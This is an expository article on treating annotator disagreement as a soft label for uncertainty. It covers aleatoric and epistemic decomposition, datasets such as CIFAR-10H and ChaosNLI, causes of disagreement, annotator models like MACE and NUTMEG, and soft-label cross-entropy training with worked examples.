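# Annotator disagreement as a label for uncertainty, and how the choice of annotators biases it

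## What does it mean to use disagreement as a label for uncertainty?

Models that sort texts or images into categories learn from examples, or items, that people called annotators have labelled. Annotators often disagree when several of them label the same item, and developers have usually kept only the label with the most votes. Developers can instead keep all the votes and train the model to predict how they are distributed, so that it also learns how ambiguous the item is. The people who labelled a dataset are its annotator pool.

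In natural language inference, an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) suggests that a typical split among 100 annotators might be 62 for entailment, 25 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a similar real item, which pairs the premise "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again" with the hypothesis that Sir James finds it absurd. For this item, 63 annotators chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. A nod may or may not mean agreement, so an annotator can choose neutral without misreading the premise.

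The majority label for the 62/25/13 pair, also called the hard or voted label, is "entailment". A model that trains on it gets the same target as it would for a pair on which all 100 annotators agreed on entailment, or one on which entailment won by 34 votes to 33 and 33. The majority label discards the other 38 labels, which show that neutral was about twice as popular as contradiction. Kohli blames training on majority labels for models that are overconfident on ambiguous items.

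The label distribution keeps what the vote discards. It is the share of annotators who chose each label, here (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), and it becomes a soft label when a developer uses it as the training target in place of the single winner. To express its spread in one number, researchers mostly use entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of label k. For the example this gives 0.43 + 0.50 + 0.38, or about 1.31 bits. Unanimity gives zero, and an even three-way split gives the maximum of about 1.58 bits. The Sir James pair comes to only 1.06 bits although its winning share is nearly the same, because almost all its dissenters went to one label. Swapping the labels around leaves the entropy unchanged, so a model can get an item's entropy right and its label distribution badly wrong.

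### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those 1.31 bits of "uncertainty" could come from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), or from both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric, because nobody can do better than giving each side a probability of one half. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give one half to each answer when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle the question.

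With labels, the task is to predict what the next annotator will choose. A person who knew the 62/25/13 shares exactly would still guess wrong 38 times in 100, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A person who had seen only three labels would also be unsure of the shares. This additional uncertainty is epistemic, and more labels reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds jointly, also treats epistemic uncertainty as zero when the distribution is known exactly, even if several labels remain possible.

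The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each item but separate cleanly when it has two, so uncertainty that looked like chance was due to missing information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case that does not fit easily into either category, because no amount of the usual data removes the uncertainty but a single observation of another kind does. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) report in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that it is still disputed whether the two-way split should be kept. For annotation, it is enough to define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever would remain after collecting any number of further labels under the same conditions.

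### The annotator, the pool, and what anyone knows of the pool

"The same conditions" includes the same annotators, which is easy to forget. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) offers a three-level notation that makes this explicit.

At the lowest level, each annotator a has a personal label distribution for item x, written πₐ(x). Someone who leans towards entailment on the Sir James pair but could easily have said neutral might have the distribution (0.7, 0.3, 0). The label they give is one draw from that distribution.

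Next comes the pool. If the chance that the next label comes from annotator a is wₐ, with all the weights summing to one, the pool's label distribution is a weighted average:

p(x) = Σₐ wₐ πₐ(x)

This literature calls the entropy of p(x) aleatoric uncertainty. It depends on how each person reads the item and on the weights, so a different mix of annotators can change an item's "irreducible" uncertainty even if nobody changes their mind.

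Many papers make an assumption under which the weights don't matter. For example, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all annotators draw their labels independently from the same distribution. If this were true, every πₐ(x) would equal p(x), the weights would make no difference, and the entropy would depend only on the item. The further the assumption is from the truth, the more the weights can affect the entropy.

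The pool's distribution also doesn't show where the spread comes from. If half the annotators always answer entailment and the other half always answer neutral, the pool has p(x) = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and an entropy of one bit. The same values result if every annotator is equally likely to give either answer. Lail makes the equivalent point for numerical scores, where one rating per annotator per item isn't enough to separate differences between people from variation within each person. This scheme counts both kinds of variation as aleatoric.

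The top level is knowledge of the pool. Nobody observes p(x), only a handful of labels drawn from it. With 100 labels the estimate of a 62% share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with five labels about 22. Lail splits the total uncertainty about the next label, y, into two terms:

H(m) = E[H(p(x))] + I(y; p(x))

Here m is the average of all the pool distributions still consistent with the labels so far, each weighted by its plausibility. The first term, the expected entropy of the pool, is the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information, is the epistemic part, and it measures how much we would learn about p(x) from the next label. If we know the pool is evenly split, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. The total is also one bit if we know the pool is unanimous but don't yet know which label it chose. In that case the uncertainty is all epistemic,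 and a single label removes it.

Lail tested the split in August 2026 on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra predicted the rolls of each die from a verbal description, and a small statistical model combined the prediction with up to ten actual rolls. As rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The arithmetic works as it should, but a die has a fixed distribution and no weights, so the experiment doesn't address the difficulty at the pool level.

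### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Two datasets come up again and again in this work, because few others have enough labels per item to estimate p(x) at all well.

The first, CIFAR-10H, holds labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and asked each to sort 200 images. After dropping 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. They argued that the most common label alone is the best training target only if every other label has probability zero. They chose CIFAR-10 partly for its poor resolution (32 by 32 pixels), since people rarely disagree about sharp photographs. Even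 so, most of the images are clear, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1.

The Sir James votes come from ChaosNLI. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) gathered 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two older datasets, 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. SNLI's premises are image captions (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026), while MNLI draws on a broader range of speech and writing. Nie and colleagues also labelled 1,532 items from a related two-answer task, which Kohli and Lail both leave out.

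Nie and colleagues chose these pairs because only three of the five existing labels for each agreed. For comparison, they collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. Those pairs had an average entropy of 0.31, against 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Results on ChaosNLI therefore apply to contested pairs and may not hold for ordinary ones.

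To pass the screening, applicants had to get five easy items right, and 39.9% failed. The screening then excluded others for low accuracy on hidden test items, on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed. Carelessness is therefore a weak explanation for the disagreement that remains. But the screening also gives a weight of zero to people who too often disagree with an overwhelming majority.

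With 100 labels instead of five, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new hundred chose neutral. If the original five had come from the same pool as the new hundred, three or more of them would have chosen entailment about three times in a thousand. Nie and colleagues picked out pairs with close votes from a set of 10,000, so luck could explain some cases like this. A different pool or different instructions could also explain them, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the votes alone.

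Both datasets depart from the notation, which treats each label as a random draw from πₐ(x). The annotators had to give a single answer, and the ChaosNLI instructions told anyone who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category". Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that this can hide uncertainty. If every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, all of them report the first, and the labels have zero entropy even though everyone finds the item nearly impossible to decide. Forced choices can also overstate uncertainty. If half the annotators are certain of the first label and the other half lean 51 to 49 towards the second, the votes split evenly, although the average opinion favours the first label by about three to one.

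Collins and colleagues asked 248 people for probabilities instead of single labels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The entropy of the resulting soft labels had a correlation of 0.60 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H labels. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must be sampling noise, since each image had only about six annotators, but there is still little reason to treat the two ways of asking as interchangeable.

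### From error to information

For a long time, researchers usually removed disagreement from their labels. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, describes two ways of doing this. Aggregation combines the votes into one label, by majority vote or by statistical models like the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and filtering drops the items with low agreement. Language researchers increasingly doubted this approach, since even simple language tasks have debatable cases, such as whether "social" in "social media" is a noun or an adjective. In 2014, Plank and others improved a part-of-speech tagger by building annotator disagreement into its training, and in 2015 Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement is a signal worth keeping. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave inference items to 50 annotators each and found that the disagreements were reproducible, unlike random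 mistakes. The datasets CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI appeared in 2019 and 2020. By October 2025, a shared competition on learning from disagreement had reached its third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025). Its two standard tasks were predicting an item's soft label and predicting the label a particular annotator would give.

Plank coined the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. The distinction between variation and mistakes is hard to apply because a dataset records a slip and a considered minority reading in the same way. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how annotators classify the unstated links between sentences, warns that some of the variation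 is still misinterpretation.

Some recent work goes beyond soft labels and uses disagreement itself as a training label. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model with a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty. When that output was trained on annotator disagreement, its estimates reached a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.523 for the best version without such labels. In medicine, *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) justifies a similar use of experts' labels by arguing that their inconsistency "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task". This is true only if the experts' mistakes, their personal habits and the make-up of the panel all count as part of the task.

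## Which part of the disagreement is uncertainty that cannot be removed?

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how a pool of annotators divides over an item, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement. Other measures can, and which ones work depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Why annotators disagree

Some labels are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an inference item whose premise reports "little effort" to convert people in Asia to Christianity, while the hypothesis is that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One of them also chose entailment, explaining that "the speaker does not understand", which fits neither sentence, and later withdrew it. Spam, the random clicking of people who want to finish a paid task quickly, also produces wrong labels. Training, attention checks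 and reviewing the labels reduce both problems. Collecting more labels doesn't, because if annotators make mistakes on 5% of their labels, about 5% will still be mistakes after ten thousand.

Unclear instructions can lead annotators to answer different questions. If the task is to mark "hateful" posts and nobody has defined the word, one careful annotator may include insults to a single person while another counts only attacks on a group. A definition with examples would remove most of this disagreement.

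Sometimes the item lacks the context that annotators need. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) quotes the comment "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Reading the rest of the conversation would probably resolve the ambiguity, but having more annotators label the same two sentences would not.

Other items have several right answers. In *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) discuss a premise that says a man "built himself a palace" the next year and a hypothesis that says the palace took only one year to build. He may have finished it that year or only started it. Of four annotators who reviewed the possible labels, two accepted entailment and three accepted neutral, so at least one accepted both. Such disagreement comes partly from forcing a single choice, and it shrinks if annotators can mark every acceptable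 label. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos built a system that predicts the share of annotators who would accept each label, without requiring the shares to sum to one. Its distance from the real acceptance rates was 0.31, against 0.59 for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer.

An annotator can also be unsure and might pick a different label on another day. The VariErr annotators could answer "I don't know", and did so 331 times in the first round. Offering that option or asking for probabilities records the doubt, but reducing it requires a clearer item, more time or more expertise.

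People can understand an item in the same way and apply different standards to it. Ivey and colleagues give the example of vulgar praise, such as "legend" with a swear word in front of it. Some annotators find any vulgarity offensive and others don't, and each would probably give the same answer next month. These standards sometimes differ by demographic group. More care or context won't remove the differences, though a rule about vulgar praise would keep them out of the labels.

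Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement is error. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, choosing as many labels as they thought fitted and writing a sentence to explain each. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all 1,933 explanations, now anonymized, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

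Removing labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work eliminated 129 labels and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. When the other three annotators' judgements determined which labels to remove, the average fell to 1.28. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That count must include rejected explanations for labels that were kept, since removing 129 labels can affect at most 129 items. Either way, much of the variation remained after the review. The share that was error is less certain, because the annotators saw everyone's explanations during the review, and some may have been persuaded by a colleague rather than noticing a mistake of their own.

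### Noise within a person, differences between people

For numerical scores, such as an offensiveness rating between 0 and 1, Lail splits the variance of the next score, y, into three parts:

Var(y) = σ̄² + E[τ²] + Var(m)

The first part, σ̄², is noise within annotators, meaning how much one person's scores for the same item would vary around that person's own average. The second is the expected difference between annotators, where τ² is the variance of those personal averages across the pool. The third is uncertainty about the pool's mean, m. Only this third part, the epistemic one, shrinks with more labels.

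One score per annotator isn't enough to separate noise in each annotator's scoring from differences between annotators. Suppose half of a large pool always scores a comment 0.3 and the other half always scores it 0.7. The variance between annotators, τ², is then 0.04, and there is no noise. In a second large pool, every annotator gives 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, so τ² is zero and the noise variance is 0.04. If each annotator scores the comment once, about half the scores in either pool will be 0.3 and the rest 0.7.

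We can tell the pools apart by asking each person for a second score. In the divided pool everyone repeats their first score, while in the torn pool half of the annotators change theirs. Half the average squared difference between a person's two scores estimates the noise, which is zero in the divided pool and 0.04 in the torn pool. The remaining variance comes from differences between people.

Repeat labels are less useful for estimating the pool's mean. With ten annotators scoring once, the variance of the estimated mean is 0.004 in either pool. Asking the same ten again halves the variance in the torn pool but doesn't change it in the divided pool, where everyone gives the same answer as before. Ten new annotators would halve it in both. Repeats can also mislead, because people who remember their first answer may give it again, which hides noise, while people who have changed their minds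 look noisy when they are not.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of variation in labels: an item's difficulty, an annotator's general tendencies, the same annotator's particular reading of one item, and momentary noise. An annotator with no medical knowledge might mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time, while a tired one might get a true claim about Venus right once and wrong once. If annotators each label many of the same items, comparing their labels across items reveals a general tendency such as strictness without anyone labelling an item twice, but it can't distinguish a particular reading from a momentary lapse.

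Chew and colleagues concluded that the disagreement in VariErr mostly reflects stable differences between annotators, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. They modelled whether one annotator accepted another's label. They proposed that individual truths would show if the variance due to who gave the label, and to the pairing of the two annotators, far exceeded the variance due to the item. The estimates were 0.02 for who gave the label and 0.23 for the pairing, against 0.94 for the item. The only larger estimate, 1.16, was for the strictness of the reviewing annotator, which need not reflect a different reading of the sentences. With only four annotators, all the estimates of differences between people are also rough. Chew and colleagues also warn that pairs who agree may share a shortcut or the same training.

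### Disagreement as error and disagreement as data

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends partly on what the annotator was asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply one view that is set out in guidelines. A social media company needs labels of this kind when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own views, and disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to collect.

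Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group had to say whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

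| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, while a prescriptive question without guidelines removed none. Annotators' opinions of the posts may not have changed, because the guidelines had them answer a question about rules instead of one about their opinions.

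Descriptive instructions create a problem for soft labels because they specify no right answer. A researcher can't easily tell an unusual belief from a careless click, and low agreement no longer indicates poor work. Prescriptive instructions make errors easier to find, but no guidelines cover every case, so annotators use their own judgement for the rest. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. These records would help show whether annotators who disagreed had chosen different rules or read the same rule differently.

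Even with identical definitions, the arrangement of the task affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When both questions shared one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. When they labelled all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language, the shares were 33.5% and 54.4%. The reverse order gave 31.8% and 59.0%. In these two-pass layouts, each label was more common when its question came first, and Kern and colleagues suspect that tired annotators did worse on their second pass.

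The effect carried over weakly to models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT, a 2018 language model, on the labels from each layout. At detecting offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from another. Kern and colleagues leave open whether layout effects are noise. They are noise if each tweet has one true label, but if the labels from every layout are equally valid, changing the layout slightly changed what "hate speech" means in the dataset.

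### Models that separate error from difference

Statisticians have long tried to find errors from the pattern of labels alone. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has their own rate of making each kind of error, such as answering "neutral" when the truth is entailment. Both the true labels and the error rates are unknown at the start, so the algorithm begins with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The model also corrects for consistent bias, so an annotator who always swaps the same two labels is as informative as one who never errs.

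MACE (Hovy and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model of error. On each item, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", answering from habit regardless of the item. The annotator's competence is the probability of not spamming. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) reports that models of this family describe annotators and items better than agreement statistics do, and identify correct labels better than majority voting does. The second result assumes that each item has a correct label.

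If a fifth of the pool consistently finds vulgar praise offensive, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE will both tend to treat those people's labels as errors. NUTMEG, which Ivey and colleagues introduced in 2025, models spamming as MACE does but gives each item a separate true label for each subpopulation, which the developer defines, for example by age or gender. In the model, annotator j gives their own group's true label with probability θⱼ, the competence, and otherwise answers from a personal spamming distribution. Fitting the model yields a competence score for each annotator and each group's label for each item. Annotators who disagree with the rest of the pool therefore keep a good score only if their group disagrees too.

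Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But NUTMEG needs enough annotators from each group. When a tenth of annotators spammed and the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG recovered the minority's view 92% of the time from five labels per item if the minority was 30% of the pool. If the minority was 10%, it reached only 89% even with fifteen labels per item. Ivey and colleagues also generated the artificial annotators according to NUTMEG's assumptions, so real people were bound to be harder for it to model.

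NUTMEG's results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a text model from 2024, to predict how each group would label new items. For politeness, cleaning the labels with NUTMEG first gave significantly better predictions than majority voting, MACE or the raw labels when the groups were defined by age, education or gender, but not when they were defined by race. For offensiveness, it made no significant difference. The sarcasm and vulgar-praise items, which come from the offensiveness task, suggest that this is because people's readings and standards differed within groups as well as between them. NUTMEG allows only one true label per group, so it treats a considered minority view within a group as spam.

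### A measure with room for "can't solve"

These models all need an answer from an annotator who may not have one. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure of ambiguity for tasks that also offer a "can't solve" option. It is the probability that an annotator finds the item unsolvable or, failing that, gives a different answer from a second annotator who also finds it solvable:

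amb = 1 − (Σₖ qₖ²) / (1 − q_cs)

Here q_cs is the share of annotators who choose "can't solve", and qₖ is the share who choose ordinary label k. If everyone chooses "can't solve", the ambiguity is 1 by definition. The table compares the measure with entropy for a task with two ordinary labels.

| Label A | Label B | Can't solve | Ambiguity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
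| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows why this measure is preferable to entropy. Entropy treats "can't solve" as one more label, so an image that nobody can make out scores the same as one that everybody recognises. The drawback of this measure is that an even split between two labels scores only 0.50. Klugmann and Kondermann offer a rescaled version in which an even split scores 1, but an 80/20 split then already scores 0.64.

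A high share of "can't solve" votes is a sign that annotators need a sharper image or more context. The single ambiguity score doesn't show this, because an even split over five labels scores 0.80 without any "can't solve" votes. A developer who wants to know what to fix has to look at the "can't solve" share and the split among labels separately.

Klugmann and Kondermann describe ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, inherent in the labelling process. Like Baan and colleagues, they assume that all annotators draw from the same distribution. Without that assumption, the formula still gives the probability that two randomly chosen annotators from the pool disagree, but the result depends as much on who is in the pool as on the item.

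### Is disagreement aleatoric?

Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, argue for equating disagreement with uncertainty that cannot be removed. They attribute an annotator's unreliability and lack of confidence to measurement, but argue that perfectly reliable and confident annotators might still choose different labels, which would show that the item is inherently uncertain.

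The method separates disagreement from annotators' doubt and unreliability in the training target. It turns each annotator's label into an opinion, which consists of a belief in that label and an uncertainty that together sum to one. An annotator who chooses entailment with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 contributes a belief of 0.8. If that annotator's reliability is only 0.5, the belief drops to 0.4 and the uncertainty rises to 0.6. Combining this opinion with an equally weak one for neutral gives a belief of 0.29 in each label and an uncertainty of 0.43. If both annotators had chosen entailment, the belief in it would have been 0.57, with the same uncertainty. Disagreement divides the belief between labels, while doubt and unreliability add to the uncertainty. The uncertainty falls as more opinions are combined. When all annotators are fully confident and reliable, the target is an ordinary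 soft label.

Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset that records all these sources, so they tested the method on artificial labels, where it recovered a known distribution better than plain vote shares did. Separating doubt from disagreement is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining disagreement comes from the item. Two reliable, confident annotators can disagree about whether vulgar praise is offensive even when the sentence is clear. The entropy is one bit if half the pool finds it offensive, 0.47 bits if a tenth does, and zero if the pool includes only people from one side.

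Disagreement is irreducible only for a fixed pool of annotators, a fixed question and a fixed context. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about the same posts. Reading the rest of a conversation can also settle whether a comment is sarcastic. Lail's paper calls aleatoric uncertainty "a property of the item" in its introduction and "a property of the pool" where it defines the model.

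There is still a good case for treating all disagreement as uncertainty that cannot be removed when the task is narrow. A model that sees only the text and has to predict the next label from the same pool, under the same instructions, can't do better than the pool's label distribution. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether annotators disagree because of slips, sarcasm or settled views. But the same distribution can be wrong for other annotators or instructions. A model that had perfectly learned the descriptive labels for Röttger and colleagues' 200 posts would predict disagreement about 26% of the time, while the group with detailed guidelines disagreed about 6% of the time.

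## How is a model trained on a distribution of labels?

A model that sorts items into categories gives each label k a score, zₖ, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The output is therefore already a distribution, q, even if the model has only seen majority labels. To train it on label distributions, a developer can keep the same model and change only the target in the loss (the number that training reduces).

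### The soft-label loss

The standard loss for such models is cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the target for label k. With a majority label, the target is 1 for the most-chosen label and 0 for the rest, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the most-chosen label. With a soft label, pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, so the loss depends on the probability the model gives to every label that at least one annotator chose. Training software uses natural logarithms, so the losses below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

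The loss has two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' labels, which the model can't change. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the target. It can't fall below zero because ln t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting qₖ/pₖ for t, multiplying by pₖ and summing over the labels with votes gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ). Over those labels, the shares pₖ sum to one and the probabilities qₖ sum to at most one, so the right-hand side is at most zero.

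The loss is therefore smallest when q equals p. If p is the pool's label distribution, the remaining loss is the entropy of that distribution, which is the pool's aleatoric uncertainty.

Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reject it as a measure because they mistakenly believe it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on one label. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reverse divergence is 0.51 when the model is certain of the first label and zero when it predicts the shares exactly. The direction matters only if the model can't match the shares, in which case the reverse divergence tends to favour predictions concentrated on the popular labels.

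To see how training reaches the minimum, we can write the loss in terms of the scores. Since ln qₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the shares sum to one,

L = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ pₖzₖ

and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The slope of the loss with respect to a label's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the slope, so the score rises if the model gives the label too little probability and falls if it gives too much. The score stops changing when the two probabilities are equal.

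### One step on a 60/40 item

Suppose 60% of the annotators chose label A and 40% chose B, and the model starts with an even guess and both scores at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each step subtract the whole slope from the scores. (A real network changes weights that many items share, usually in much smaller steps.)

With the soft label, the slopes are 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for A and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for B. The scores become 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of A rises to 0.55. With the majority label, the slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.73. The table shows further steps of both runs, with the loss measured against the 60/40 shares throughout.

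| Steps | Probability of A, soft label | Loss | Probability of A, majority label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

After one training step on the majority label, the model predicts the annotators' labels worse than its initial even guess did. The slope of the majority-label loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of A.

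Real networks don't always go that far, because their training data contains many items that they can't tell apart and whose majority labels differ. Suppose 60% of the annotator pool would choose label A on each of these items. The majority of five annotators would then choose A on about 68% of the items, and the majority of 100 on about 97%. A model that can't tell the items apart would learn those rates instead of 60%. Majority labels therefore exaggerate the pool's preference for A, and the exaggeration grows with the number of voters.

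A soft label is calculated from the votes that a developer happened to collect, so the loss on a single item is lowest when the model predicts the shares in those votes rather than the shares the whole annotator pool would give. These sampling errors tend to cancel over many similar items, because a sample's share equals the pool's share on average. But a network with enough capacity can memorise each item's share, including the sampling noise.

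### Training on one vote at a time

A developer can also train towards the pool's distribution without soft labels, by treating each annotator's label as an ordinary training target. If the label is y, the loss is −ln q_y, and the slope for each possible label is its predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for y and 0 for the rest. On the 60/40 item, when the model predicts 50/50, six labels in ten give slopes of −0.5 and 0.5, and four in ten give 0.5 and −0.5. The averages are −0.1 and 0.1, exactly as with the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this equality holds for any label distribution if training draws the labels at random from it.

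Individual steps are much less steady, however. The average squared length of the vector of slopes is

‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

The first term approaches zero as the model learns the shares, but the other two don't depend on the model. Together they equal the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree, which is 0.48 for the 60/40 item and zero for a unanimous one. This is also Klugmann and Kondermann's ambiguity score for an item without "can't solve" votes. Single labels therefore add the most noise to training on the items that people dispute.

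Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared three ways of training on a distribution of labels. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000. The first method used soft labels. The second drew a new label for each image from its distribution on every pass through the data. The third, called multipass, used each image's actual votes in a shuffled order, one per pass, and repeated them once all had been used.

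Soft labels, random draws and multipass did about equally well when they had all of the roughly 51 votes per image. The loss against the annotators' label distributions was 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for random draws, a difference that chance could easily explain, and 0.494 for multipass in a smaller set of runs. Majority labels gave 0.728. Label smoothing, which takes the same small amount of probability from every majority label and spreads it evenly over the classes, gave 0.626. Accuracy on the majority label varied less, from 85.7% with majority labels to about 87% with soft labels or single votes.

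Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the label distributions among the images. The loss rose to 2.30, the same as for an even guess over ten classes, and accuracy fell to 12%. They conclude that each image has to keep its own distribution. But shuffling also gives most images the wrong majority label, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern of disagreement matters too. Swapping distributions only among images with the same majority label would have tested that.

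They then gave the methods fewer votes per image, sampling 5, 10, 25 or 50 from the full distribution. The table shows the loss measured against the full distribution.

| Votes per image | Soft label | Random draws | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better every time, as did a second version of multipass that used a different order. The improvement tended to be larger for images whose few votes poorly represented the full distribution, but the correlations were weak (0.05 to 0.16). A plausible explanation is that a soft label from five votes gives the network the same wrong proportions on every pass, while changing labels make those proportions harder to learn.

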